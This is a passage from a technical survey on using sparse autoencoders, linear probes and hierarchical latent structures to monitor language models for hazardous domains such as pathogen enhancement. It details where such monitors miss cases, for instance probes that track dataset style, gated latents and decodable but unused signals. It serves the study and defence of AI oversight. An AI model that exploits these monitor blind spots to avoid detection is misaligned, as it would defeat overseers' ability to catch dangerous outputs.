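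But the SAEs in the table also differed in sparsity. The two smaller ones allowed 32 active latents, and the largest allowed 128. When the researchers allowed 128 in the smaller SAEs too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that tight limits on active latents may be the main cause of feature splitting. This fits the earlier finding that sparser SAEs absorb more, and suggests that some of the apparent effect of dictionary size comes from sparsity.

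### How far the evidence conflicts

The seed results are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Peng and colleagues also retrained some of their Gemini SAEs with a new seed, and the overlap fell with size, as Paulo and Belrose had found:

| Source | Model | SAE type | Latents | Latents with a match in another SAE of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | ReLU | up to 98,304 | 94% |
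| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK | 131,072 | 30% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | TopK | 512 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | TopK | 4,096 | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | TopK | 32,768 | 54.5% |

Paulo and Belrose required both encoder and decoder directions to match, so their percentages would probably be somewhat higher if they had compared only decoder directions, as the others did. The disagreement is mainly about how to interpret the unmatched latents. Peng and colleagues see a stable core of common features and a tail of rarer ones that the SAE is too small to recover properly. Paulo and Belrose doubt that there is a unique set of features to recover, though their view is also compatible with a stable core.

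The atomic theory's strongest evidence comes from embedding models, but overseers need to monitor models that generate text. A generative model computes new activations for every token, and these carry information about grammar, spelling and whatever else helps predict the next word, as well as the topic. Topic categories may therefore be cleaner in an embedding of a whole text. Peng and colleagues say a natural next step is to test activations inside generative models.

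Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence from generative models. In Gemma 2 2B, between 48% and 68% of latents were stable, depending on the layer and dictionary size, and no more than about 4% were unstable, which supports a common core of latents. But larger dictionaries aren't reliably more or less stable. Going from 16,384 latents to 65,536 cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2 and raised it from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia.

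All these percentages depend on what counts as a match. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so they can differ considerably. More importantly for a monitor, latents with identical decoder directions can fire on different texts, as the absorbed infection latent showed.

Comparing when latents fire is a better test, and on that measure persistence at 4,096 latents was 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. The threshold was a correlation of 0.7, which still allows large gaps. Suppose one latent fires on every case of a rare category, and another fires on a fraction $R$ of those cases and nothing else. If both are either on or off, their correlation is about $\sqrt{R}$, so the second latent would pass even if it fired on only 49% of the cases. An overseer can't assume that a persistent latent covers the same cases in every dictionary.

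Repeatability also doesn't prove that a latent matches one of the model's features. If the training loss favours absorption, different seeds may all produce the same absorbed latent. But a stable latent does at least reflect something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many still had descriptions that scored well. An unstable latent with a persuasive label is therefore weak evidence about the model.

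The choice of sparsity is the hardest part of the dispute to settle, because the recovery principle requires the SAE's limit to match $K$, and nobody knows $K$ for a real model. Setting the limit too low can merge parents with their children, but setting it higher can make latents less stable. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents instead of 32 in their 4,096-latent SAEs, persistence fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. Gerasimov and colleagues also found more unstable latents in TopK SAEs with looser limits.

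A sparsity penalty that is too weak can also produce spurious categories. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes small networks trained on an artificial task with a known upper limit on the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features that SAEs found levelled off with a suitable penalty, but kept growing at every size tested with a very weak one. This supports the idea that a network can have a definite number of features, but finding that number required a suitable penalty, and knowing the upper limit made it possible to recognise which penalties were suitable.

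Even with good settings, training may also fail to find the best dictionary, and the recovery principle applies only to SAEs whose loss is close to the minimum. In Plascencia's experiments on artificial data, a typical latent had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature. About eight features were present at a time both there and in the more successful simulations by Peng and colleagues, but the features shared 64 dimensions in Plascencia's experiments and 512 in Peng's. Peng's simulations may therefore have been an easier case, and it is unclear which of the two a real model resembles more.

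### Picking one dictionary

If Leask and colleagues are right that dictionary size should depend on the task, an overseer should tune it for the monitored domain. That means collecting labelled texts from the domain, testing SAEs of several sizes and sparsities on them, and choosing the SAE whose latents miss the fewest cases for an acceptable number of false alarms. The final score needs to come from separate texts, because a latent selected from many candidates across several dictionaries will look better than it is on the texts used to choose it.

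If the atomic theory is right, an overseer would have reason to train the largest SAE they can, with a generous limit on active latents. A broad category such as virology should become reliable once the dictionary is large enough, even if it disappears at some intermediate size. Latents for rare subjects would appear last, and a larger dictionary would include one for pathogen enhancement only if the model represents that domain as a separate feature.

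Larger dictionaries can have less reliable latents, though. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures sensitivity, or how consistently latents fire on texts that fit them, in 29 public SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. At any given size, it was higher when more latents were active. This is one reason to try allowing more active latents in a moderately large SAE before switching to a much larger one.

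For a common subject, such as infectious disease, following the theory seems reasonable, since frequent features persist across sizes and seeds more often than rare ones. The case for tuning is stronger for a rare domain, where the evidence for a stable set of latents is weakest. Retraining once with a new seed would show whether a promising latent was specific to one run. An overseer who has the compute for several runs could also combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE from them, with almost no loss in reconstruction. But choosing latents for their stability could discard an unstable one that detects the monitored domain, so the overseer would have to measure recall again on the new SAE.

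## Whether broad and narrow subjects can be recovered as a hierarchy

A library catalogue places influenza under virology and virology under biology. An ordinary SAE's dictionary is a flat list, and its training loss doesn't require the virology latent to be active whenever the influenza latent is. A large enough dictionary may recover both subjects, but researchers have also tried to build the hierarchy into the dictionary. An overseer could then start with a broad latent that has no gaps and work down to the narrower subject of concern. How well this works depends partly on whether the model itself arranges subjects hierarchically.

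### Parent and child directions in the model

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) work out what a hierarchy should look like at a model's final layer, which determines the next token. They define a concept by the tokens that belong to it, so "mammal" comes under "animal" because every mammal word is also an animal word. Adding the vector for "animal" to an activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between a mammal word and a bird word. If those odds changed, the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

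From this requirement they prove that a parent's vector is perpendicular to whatever the child adds to it:

$$\ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}) = 0$$

If "animal" is $(1, 0, 0)$, then "mammal" could be $(1, 1, 0)$ and "bird" $(1, 0, 1)$. "Mammal" and "bird" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share the parent "animal".

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words scored close to 1 along that vector and random words close to 0, as the theory predicts. They also added the vector from "plant" to "animal". On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1, while the log-odds of reptile words against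 mammal words fell by only 0.06. The second figure has a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to multiply or divide the odds by more than three, so the separation holds on average but not for every pair of words.

The perpendicular pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and a longer follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. The 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper includes controls that partly answer this objection. The pattern disappeared when they paired a child category with a random parent. It survived when they shuffled the word vectors, so the estimation method alone can produce it. They then drew each category's words independently,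 so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. With that change, only the real vectors stayed close to perpendicular.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) keeps the hierarchy but does not require exactly perpendicular directions. It derives the arrangement from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, the main directions of variation separate broad groups first and narrower ones later, and language models show the same pattern. If this is right, a model's hierarchy should reflect which subjects people write about together. For example, gain-of-function research could end up close to pandemic politics, even if a biologist would classify them separately.

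None of these results applies directly to a monitored domain. Park and colleagues studied only the final layer, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that their method handles only single-token concepts, which excludes "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. The 2026 paper's method instead learns a linear map from a child concept's activation at one layer to its parent's at a later layer. A monitored domain such as "pathogen enhancement" is also several tokens long, and many texts about it never use the phrase.

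The geometry clarifies what goes wrong in an SAE. In the earlier absorption example, the virus latent pointed along $p + c$, which is the correct direction for the child concept according to Park and colleagues. The problem is that the infection latent stops firing. Park and colleagues suggest that dictionaries should instead represent "animal" and, separately, what mammals or birds add to it.

### Matryoshka SAEs

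Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to protect broad latents. Their design takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, and training works as follows:

1. Put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of nested dictionaries. For Gemma 2 2B, these were the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all 65,536.
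2. Encode the activation once, using the whole dictionary.
3. Rebuild the activation five times, each time using only the latents in one of the nested dictionaries.
4. Add up the five errors and train on the total.

Leaving out a small term that keeps latents from going permanently silent, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The early latents can't rely on the later ones, so they have to cover whatever is most widely useful.

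The infection and virus features show why this discourages absorption. Take a text about the virus, $x = p + c$, and an SAE with two latents, of which the first must also work alone. Bussmann and colleagues used a sparsity penalty at every level in their experiments on artificial data, so the table includes one, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Encoding | Loss with the first latent alone | Loss with both latents | Total |
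|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0.71 | 2.71 |

Only the middle column of losses applies to an ordinary SAE, so the absorbed encoding has the lower loss. In the nested SAE, the faithful encoding has the lower loss, because the inner dictionary has nothing to reconstruct the input with when the infection latent is inactive. The margin is small, though, and with the same latent values, a penalty above about 0.63 would give the absorbed encoding the lower loss again. Nesting therefore reduces the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it.

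For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents but lets individual tokens use more or fewer. With an average of 40 active, the two designs compared as follows:

| | Matryoshka | Ordinary BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance accounted for | 70% | 72% |

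Matryoshka training greatly reduced absorption with a small loss of accuracy, though it took about 50% longer than ordinary training. When more latents were allowed to be active, the language model predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka reconstructions as from the ordinary ones.

Matryoshka SAEs also show an improvement outside spelling tasks. In ordinary SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" when the dictionary grew from 300 latents to 1,000, because a separate latent fired on "Lily" instead. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents kept the broad latent intact and also had narrow latents for Lily and Sue. On 35 classification tasks for Gemma, including professions and news topics, the best single latent did better in Matryoshka SAEs than in ordinary BatchTopK ones.

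The small inner dictionaries could bring back feature hedging, where one latent mixes correlated features, because the innermost has only 2,048 latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in another training run or at another sparsity. Nesting protects broad latents that training would tend to produce anyway, but it does little to create a latent for a rare subject.

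### Tree SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which narrow latents belong under which broad one. Researchers usually infer this afterwards from coverage, calling latent A the parent of latent B if B almost never fires without A. This method can identify false parents. In an example from *Tree SAE*, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" had perfect coverage of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was also weakly active on political words. Latents that fire on a large share of all tokens are also a problem, since they appear to be parents of almost every other latent.

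The paper therefore requires the parent to help reconstruct the child's concept as well. It trains a probe to find the concept's direction, $d_c^*$, and compares it with the decoder directions of the child, $d_c$, and the parent, $d_p$:

$$S = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p)$$

The score is high only if both latents point towards the concept. The time latent and the political latent had a low score.

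A Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. It arranges latents in levels and assigns each one a parent at a lower-numbered level, or no parent at all. A latent with a parent can fire only when the parent does:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if its parent is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The SAE then rebuilds the activation from the top level alone, from the top two levels, and so on, and training minimises the sum of the errors. The parent therefore has to reconstruct part of the activation before the child adds detail. Under an ordinary loss, the child could do all of that reconstruction itself, even if its parent were unrelated.

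A fixed tree would leave many latents under parents that rarely fire. Every few thousand steps, the training procedure therefore moves latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens to parents with a high accumulated loss per child. Halfway through training, it detaches any latents that are still not firing from their parents.

On GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and between 32 and 80 active, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did much better than an ordinary TopK SAE. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than either of the others. Far more of their parent and child pairs met both conditions, although some pairs still made no sense. Their main drawback is silent latents. Reassignment removed nearly all of these in one test, but the paper still reports more of them than in other designs.

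A worse drawback for monitoring is that the gate can make an overseer miss texts. Suppose the parent latent, for infection, fires on 900 of 1,000 texts about a virus. In an ordinary SAE, the child latent, for the virus, can still fire on the other 100, so an overseer who watches both latents can catch all 1,000. In a Tree SAE, the gate switches the child off whenever the parent is off, so the overseer misses those 100 texts. The hierarchy still looks perfect, because the child never fires without its parent. The gate is safe only if training has made the parent reliable, and researchers have checked that mostly on first-letter tasks.

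### Scoring a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues tried to define what a good hierarchy requires before comparing designs. Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements:

- each latent corresponds to something people can understand;
- a child is more specific than its parent;
- children of the same parent are related to one another;
- an active child comes with an active parent (activation implication);
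- the parent is usually at least as strongly active as the child;
- an active parent often comes with at least one active child;
- the parent's activity rises with that of its children (conditional correlation).

Activation implication is a conditional probability. If $A_p$ and $A_c$ are 1 when the parent and child latents are active and 0 when they aren't, then

$$s_{ai}(p, c) = P(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1)$$

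Conditional correlation compares the parent's activity $a_p$ with that of its most active child:

$$s_{cc}(p) = \rho\Big(a_p(x),\ \max_{c \in C(p)} a_c(x)\Big)$$

Here $C(p)$ is the set of children, $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, and the calculation uses only inputs on which at least one child is active.

A pair of latents can have the best possible value on one score and the worst possible value on the other. In the earlier example of soft absorption, the infection latent weakened but stayed active as the virus feature grew from strength 1 to 2. If the virus latent's activity follows that feature, $s_{ai}$ over this range is 1 and $s_{cc}$ is −1.

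The researchers compared six designs, all on images. They trained SAEs with about 6,100 latents on three image encoders, then linked a child to a parent if the parent was active in at least about 90% of the child's weighted activity. H-SAE, which has a fixed hierarchy, needed no such step. These are the results for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, averaged over three runs:

| Design | Source of structure | Latents in the hierarchy | Greatest depth | Variance missed |
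|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | None | 2,120 | 3.7 | 11.0% |
| EWG-SAE | Groups with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 2.7 | 13.6% |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | Growing dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | Growing numbers of active latents | 3,341 | 5.7 | 11.2% |
| Matching pursuit | Latents chosen one at a time | 0 | none | 6.1% |
| H-SAE | 16 fixed children for each of 361 parents | 6,137 | 2.0 | 11.5% |

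About a third of the ordinary SAE's latents formed groups in which the children were related to each other and more specific than the parent, which is better than one might expect. But when a parent was active, it was rare for any of its children to be active too, and the SAE also showed the soft absorption described earlier.

Better reconstruction did not mean a better hierarchy. A matching pursuit SAE, the design in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), picks the latent that best explains the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. It left by far the least variance unexplained but produced no hierarchy on CLIP, probably because subtracting a parent makes similar latents less likely to fire. When Grandien and colleagues linked its latents by a different measure, an active child had an active parent only 12% of the time. *Tree SAE* likewise found that this design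 reconstructed GPT-2's activations best but showed more feature absorption than an ordinary SAE.

H-SAE failed in the opposite way. Its design forces parent and child features to fire together, but the children were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning. A monitor built on such a hierarchy would list subjects that the network doesn't have.

The nested-sparsity version of Matryoshka performed best and was the only design whose hierarchy went much beyond two levels. Some of that depth may be repetition, because about 1,700 of its latents fired together with a sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one. In every design, the average conditional correlation was above zero, but many parents still showed soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a consistent SAE with more active latents might be more useful than a sparser, inconsistent one.

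How far these scores apply to text is uncertain. CLIP gives an SAE one activation per picture, whereas a language model gives it one per token. The trends were similar for all three encoders, which suggests that SAE training caused them, but all three encoders processed pictures. The groupings also depended on what each encoder had learned. In CLIP, swimming pools and billiard tables shared a parent, apparently because captions use "pool" for both. A language model could make a similar mistake by grouping computer viruses with biological ones.

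### Subjects with several parents

Every latent in a Tree SAE has at most one parent. That structure suits a classification of birds but not dual-use subjects, which belong under several parents. Work that resembles pathogen enhancement, for example, comes up in virology, vaccine development and weapons policy.

Suppose an overseer has 100 monitored texts. A virology latent fires on 60 of them, a vaccine latent on 45 and a weapons-policy latent on 20, with some overlap, and every text activates at least one. If the tree has a single enhancement latent, its recall can't exceed 60% if it's placed under virology, or 20% if it's placed under weapons policy. Training might instead produce three enhancement latents, one in each branch. Together they could cover all 100 texts, but an overseer who searched only below virology would find only one of the three latents. A latent's position in the tree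 also may not reflect its meaning, because the reassignment rule moves spare latents to wherever the training loss is high.

Grandien and colleagues let a latent have several parents, and this appears to be common in their graphs. Dividing the number of links by the number of latents with a parent gives about 1.5 parents per child for the ordinary SAE, 1.8 and 2.1 for the two Matryoshka designs, and 3.2 for EWG-SAE. Near-duplicate parents could inflate these averages, so the encoder's own categories may overlap less than the averages imply. Even so, a strict tree would discard many of the relationships found in the latents. A Matryoshka SAE avoids this problem because it orders latents without assigning parents.

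Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a lattice instead of a tree. A lattice is an ordering in which any two concepts have a nearest shared category above them and a nearest shared category below. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "hunts", has a direction $d_m$, and a concept with the attributes $Y$ is the region where all of them are present:

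$$R(Y) = \{v : v \cdot d_m \ge 0 \text{ for every } m \in Y\}$$

Adding an attribute shrinks the region. "Bird of prey" is the overlap of "bird" and "predator", so it belongs under both without being duplicated. Xiong reports evidence for this structure in language models' embeddings of five WordNet domains: animals, plants, food, events and cognition. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied the attributes and decided which concepts had them. Using its judgments is reasonable for attributes such as fur and feathers, but they are harder to rely on for specificity, on which human raters often disagree.

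In the lattice, it is also ambiguous to call virology, vaccine development and weapons policy "parents" of a dual-use subject. An eagle is always both a bird and a predator. A text on pathogen enhancement always involves a pathogen and an alteration, but it needn't mention vaccines or weapons policy. Requiring the latents for all three fields to be active would give a recall of at most 20% in the example, which is worse than using the virology latent alone. The domain's true parents are the parts of its definition, while the fields where it comes up only overlap with it. An overseer should probably look for the domain below its true parents and use the overlapping fields to check for missed cases.

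Even then, no combination of latents may isolate it. Zhang and colleagues treat a human concept and a latent as two sets of inputs that need not match, and ask when a group of ReLU latents, all firing together, can pick out a concept $C$ exactly. They prove that suitable latents can exist only if

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{X \setminus C} = \varnothing$$

$\text{Conv}(C)$ is the smallest region that contains all the concept's cases and everything between them, and $\overline{X \setminus C}$ is the set of inputs outside the concept, together with its limit points. The two sets must not overlap, so no outside case may lie among the concept's own. Suppose enhancement texts about viruses have the activation $(2, 0)$, those about fungi have $(0, 2)$, and a hospital guide that covers both kinds of infection has $(1, 1)$. Each latent has a flat boundary, so any latent that fires on both kinds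 of enhancement text also fires on the guide halfway between them. Adding more latents to the group doesn't help. Separate rules for viruses and fungi could exclude the guide, but the overseer would have to know that the domain has both branches.

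## What it means for a model to lack the monitored domain

An overseer may search large and small dictionaries and hierarchies without finding a latent for pathogen enhancement. The model may then lack the category in any of several senses, and a monitor that works in one case may be useless in another.

### Four situations

1. The domain has its own direction. Some part of the activation is present in texts on pathogen enhancement and absent from texts that only share their vocabulary.
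2. The domain is a combination of directions. The model represents the organism, the alteration and the dangerous property separately, and a text belongs to the domain when all three are present.
3. A probe can decode the domain, but the model makes no use of it. Labelled texts are enough to find the distinction in the activations, yet the model's behaviour doesn't depend on it.
4. No probe can decode the domain, because it depends on facts outside the text, such as who is asking and why.

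Three tests help to tell these situations apart. An overseer can compare a probe with one trained on meaningless labels, try it on text from new sources, and change the activations to see whether the model's output changes. The expected results are:

| Situation | Beats meaningless labels | Works on new text | Changing the activations changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own direction | Yes | Yes | Yes, along one direction |
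| Combination | Yes | Yes, if every part carries over | Yes, but changing one part affects other subjects too |
| Decodable but unused | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Outside the text | Only through accidental clues | No | There is nothing to change |

### One direction or several

A linear probe can detect a monitored domain even if the model has no separate feature for it. Suppose the domain is pathogen enhancement, and the model represents pathogens in the first entry of its activations and the enhancement of any organism in the second. Hospital guidance on a pathogen has the activation (1, 0), a text on improving baker's yeast has (0, 1), and a text on pathogen enhancement has (1, 1). If a probe adds the entries and flags totals above 1.5, it will catch only the text on pathogen enhancement.

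To look for a separate feature, an overseer can compare the average activations of four matched groups of texts:

$$g = \bar{x}_{\text{both}} - \bar{x}_{\text{pathogen}} - \bar{x}_{\text{enhancement}} + \bar{x}_{\text{neither}}$$

In the example, the remainder $g$ is zero. If the model had a third entry reserved for pathogen enhancement, $g$ would be (0, 0, 1). A network's processing isn't purely additive, so a nonzero remainder in a real model would only be a candidate for a separate representation of the domain, and the overseer would still have to test whether it affects the output.

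Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used a related subtraction on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they were harmful, such as a plan for a hidden indoor garden of cannabis or of tomatoes. For each of 11 risk categories, they averaged the difference in activations to get a harm vector $v_c$. They did the same across all the categories to get a general harm vector, and removed its direction $\hat{v}_g$ from each category's vector:

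$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

The researchers then added each remainder $\tilde{v}_c$ to the activations of harmless requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate and violence made the model answer yes much more often. Four others had smaller effects, and the remaining five, including fraud and malware, had little or none. So in these models, a harmful request about fraud looks like a combination of general harm and the subject of fraud. None of the 11 categories was biology, but pathogen enhancement could plausibly work the same way.

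Some categories are harder to locate in a model. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe recognised self-harm well in a Gemma model, while the direction between the average activations of the two classes separated them poorly. The paper concludes that the signal is spread over many dimensions. But a linear probe's weights also form a single direction, so the result mainly shows that subtracting one average from the other, the simplest way of finding a direction, can fail. Directions from the first and last thirds of each network also had cosine similarities of only 0.14 to 0.38, so an overseer would have to repeat the search at several layers.

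*HarmThoughts* (2026) finds more support for human categories. It labels sentences in models' written reasoning by type of harmful behaviour and finds that the types correspond to distinct directions in four models' activations. This is weak evidence that the models have those categories, because any two sets of sentences with different wording will usually have different average activations.

### Control labels

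A flexible probe can learn almost any labelling, so a high score may reflect the probe's capacity more than the model's categories. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on control labels. In a test on parts of speech, they gave each word the same random label everywhere it appeared, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels.

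They got these results on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer does nearly as well on meaningless labels as on real ones. Selectivity, the gap between those two accuracies, can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective.

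*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control labels don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes. The same problem would arise in biology, where a virus can appear in both monitored and unmonitored texts.

A better control tests for a specific shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for probes that predict which activations from a model's reasoning will let it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only their position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat that control.

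An overseer could shuffle labels among texts about the same organism. Suppose 90 of 100 texts on one virus concern enhancement, but only 10 of 100 texts on another do. A probe that detects only which virus a text is about would be right 90% of the time. Shuffling the labels within each virus preserves those proportions, so a control probe trained on the shuffled labels would also score about 90%, and selectivity would be close to zero.

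### New text

A control works only against a shortcut that someone has thought of, but testing on texts from new sources can expose others. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in models from three families. On unseen prompts from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%. On harmful prompts from two other collections, the best probe detected 43%, and several detected almost none. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B labelled nearly every new prompt harmless, so its accuracy fell from 99.4% to about 0.5% on the new harmful prompts but was 94.6% on new harmless ones.

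To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful. When the researchers reworded them, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

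The models may still have had a category for harm. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so the probes could succeed by recognising each collection's style. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored above 95% on most of the same collections. Matched pairs like those of Park, Jeong and colleagues remove much of this difference in style. When a probe for pathogen enhancement fails on new text, an overseer should therefore check the training texts before concluding that the model lacks the category.

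### Decoding and use

Even a probe that passes both tests may read information that the model ignores. Suppose two entries of an activation are both 1 on texts about pathogen enhancement and 0 on all others. The model's later layers read only the first entry, and a probe reads only the second. The probe is always right, but setting the second entry to zero doesn't change the model's output.

The same example shows why a failed intervention is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a category. The model uses the category through the first entry, but an overseer who changed only the probe's direction would miss this. To show that the model doesn't use the category, the overseer would have to remove every copy of the information that later layers could read.

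Real networks show both kinds of mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) finds that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model answered wrongly, a probe could still read the right answer from the final layer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that in image models that count objects, probes could read the count from last-layer activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing some activations changed the answer even though probes could read little from them.

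Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked inside a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and broke its activations down into SAE latents. If latent $i$ has activity $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, a probe with weights $w$ gives approximately

$$w \cdot x \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

The researchers ranked the latents by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how strongly the probe's output depends on each one, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing latents from this shared group changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

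The latents on both lists were bound to do somewhat well, because the researchers had chosen them partly for their effect on the answer. The gap was also smaller on held-out data, at 12% against 8.5%. But the probe-only latents changed the probe's score much more than the shared ones did, so a latent can strongly affect a monitor's score while having very little effect on the model's answer.

Whether a model uses a category also depends on the behaviour. Park, Jeong and colleagues added the remainder for hate and violence to harmless requests in Qwen2.5 7B. The share of requests the model judged potentially harmful rose by 61 percentage points, but it refused only 1% of the requests. Adding the remainder for illegal activity raised the share judged potentially harmful by 5 points, yet the model refused 7%. An overseer therefore has to say in advance which behaviour should change, such as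 refusals, harm judgements or next-word predictions.

### Hazardous proteins

In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) looked for hazard categories in two models trained without hazard labels: RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts how they fold. They ran 275 pairs of hazardous and harmless proteins through the models and trained probes on the activations. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random hazardous protein scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

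Related proteins have similar structures, so a probe can do well by recognising families. Yu and Olson therefore repeated the test with each group of related proteins kept entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The best layer of RFdiffusion3 gave these results:

| Input to the probe | Random split | Related proteins kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.863 | 0.763 |
| SAE latents | 0.877 | 0.817 |

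The design model separates hazardous proteins from harmless ones to some extent, even in unfamiliar families. The estimate is rough, since scores across the five rounds of the harder test ranged from 0.72 to 0.98 for the latents. The model's category may also be broader than hazard. The researchers excluded viral proteins and toxins from the harmless set, so the probe could be recognising features common to viral proteins and toxins in general. Adding harmless viral proteins to that set would test this.

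The best single latent had an AUROC of about 0.82. A latent that fires only on hazardous proteins, and on a share $R$ of them, has an AUROC of $(1 + R)/2$, so a latent of this kind with a score of 0.82 would miss 36% of hazardous proteins. About 340 latents at that layer were significantly associated with hazard, which suggests that the signal is spread across many latents.

Yu and Olson also added the average difference between hazardous and harmless activations to the model's activations while it redesigned ten hazardous proteins. A separate virulence classifier scored the redesigned proteins the same at every strength they tried. They suggest that the redesign may have left too few steps for the change to take effect. VFUSE therefore gives decent evidence that a probe can decode hazard from this model, but no evidence yet that the model uses that information.

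### Refusal and hazard

A language model's refusals might seem to show which dangerous category it uses, but they can follow a different boundary. DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, examined this in May 2026 with Gemma 2 2B and a public SAE. DeLeeuw sorted latents into groups such as "refusal" and "hazard", then checked whether they were active while the model answered 100 biology prompts at each of three levels of risk:

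| Prompts | Complied | Refusal latents active during compliance | Refused | Hazard latents active during refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 84 | 82 | 16 | 5 |
| Dual-use | 76 | 76 | 24 | 19 |
| Hazardous | 33 | 33 | 67 | 39 |

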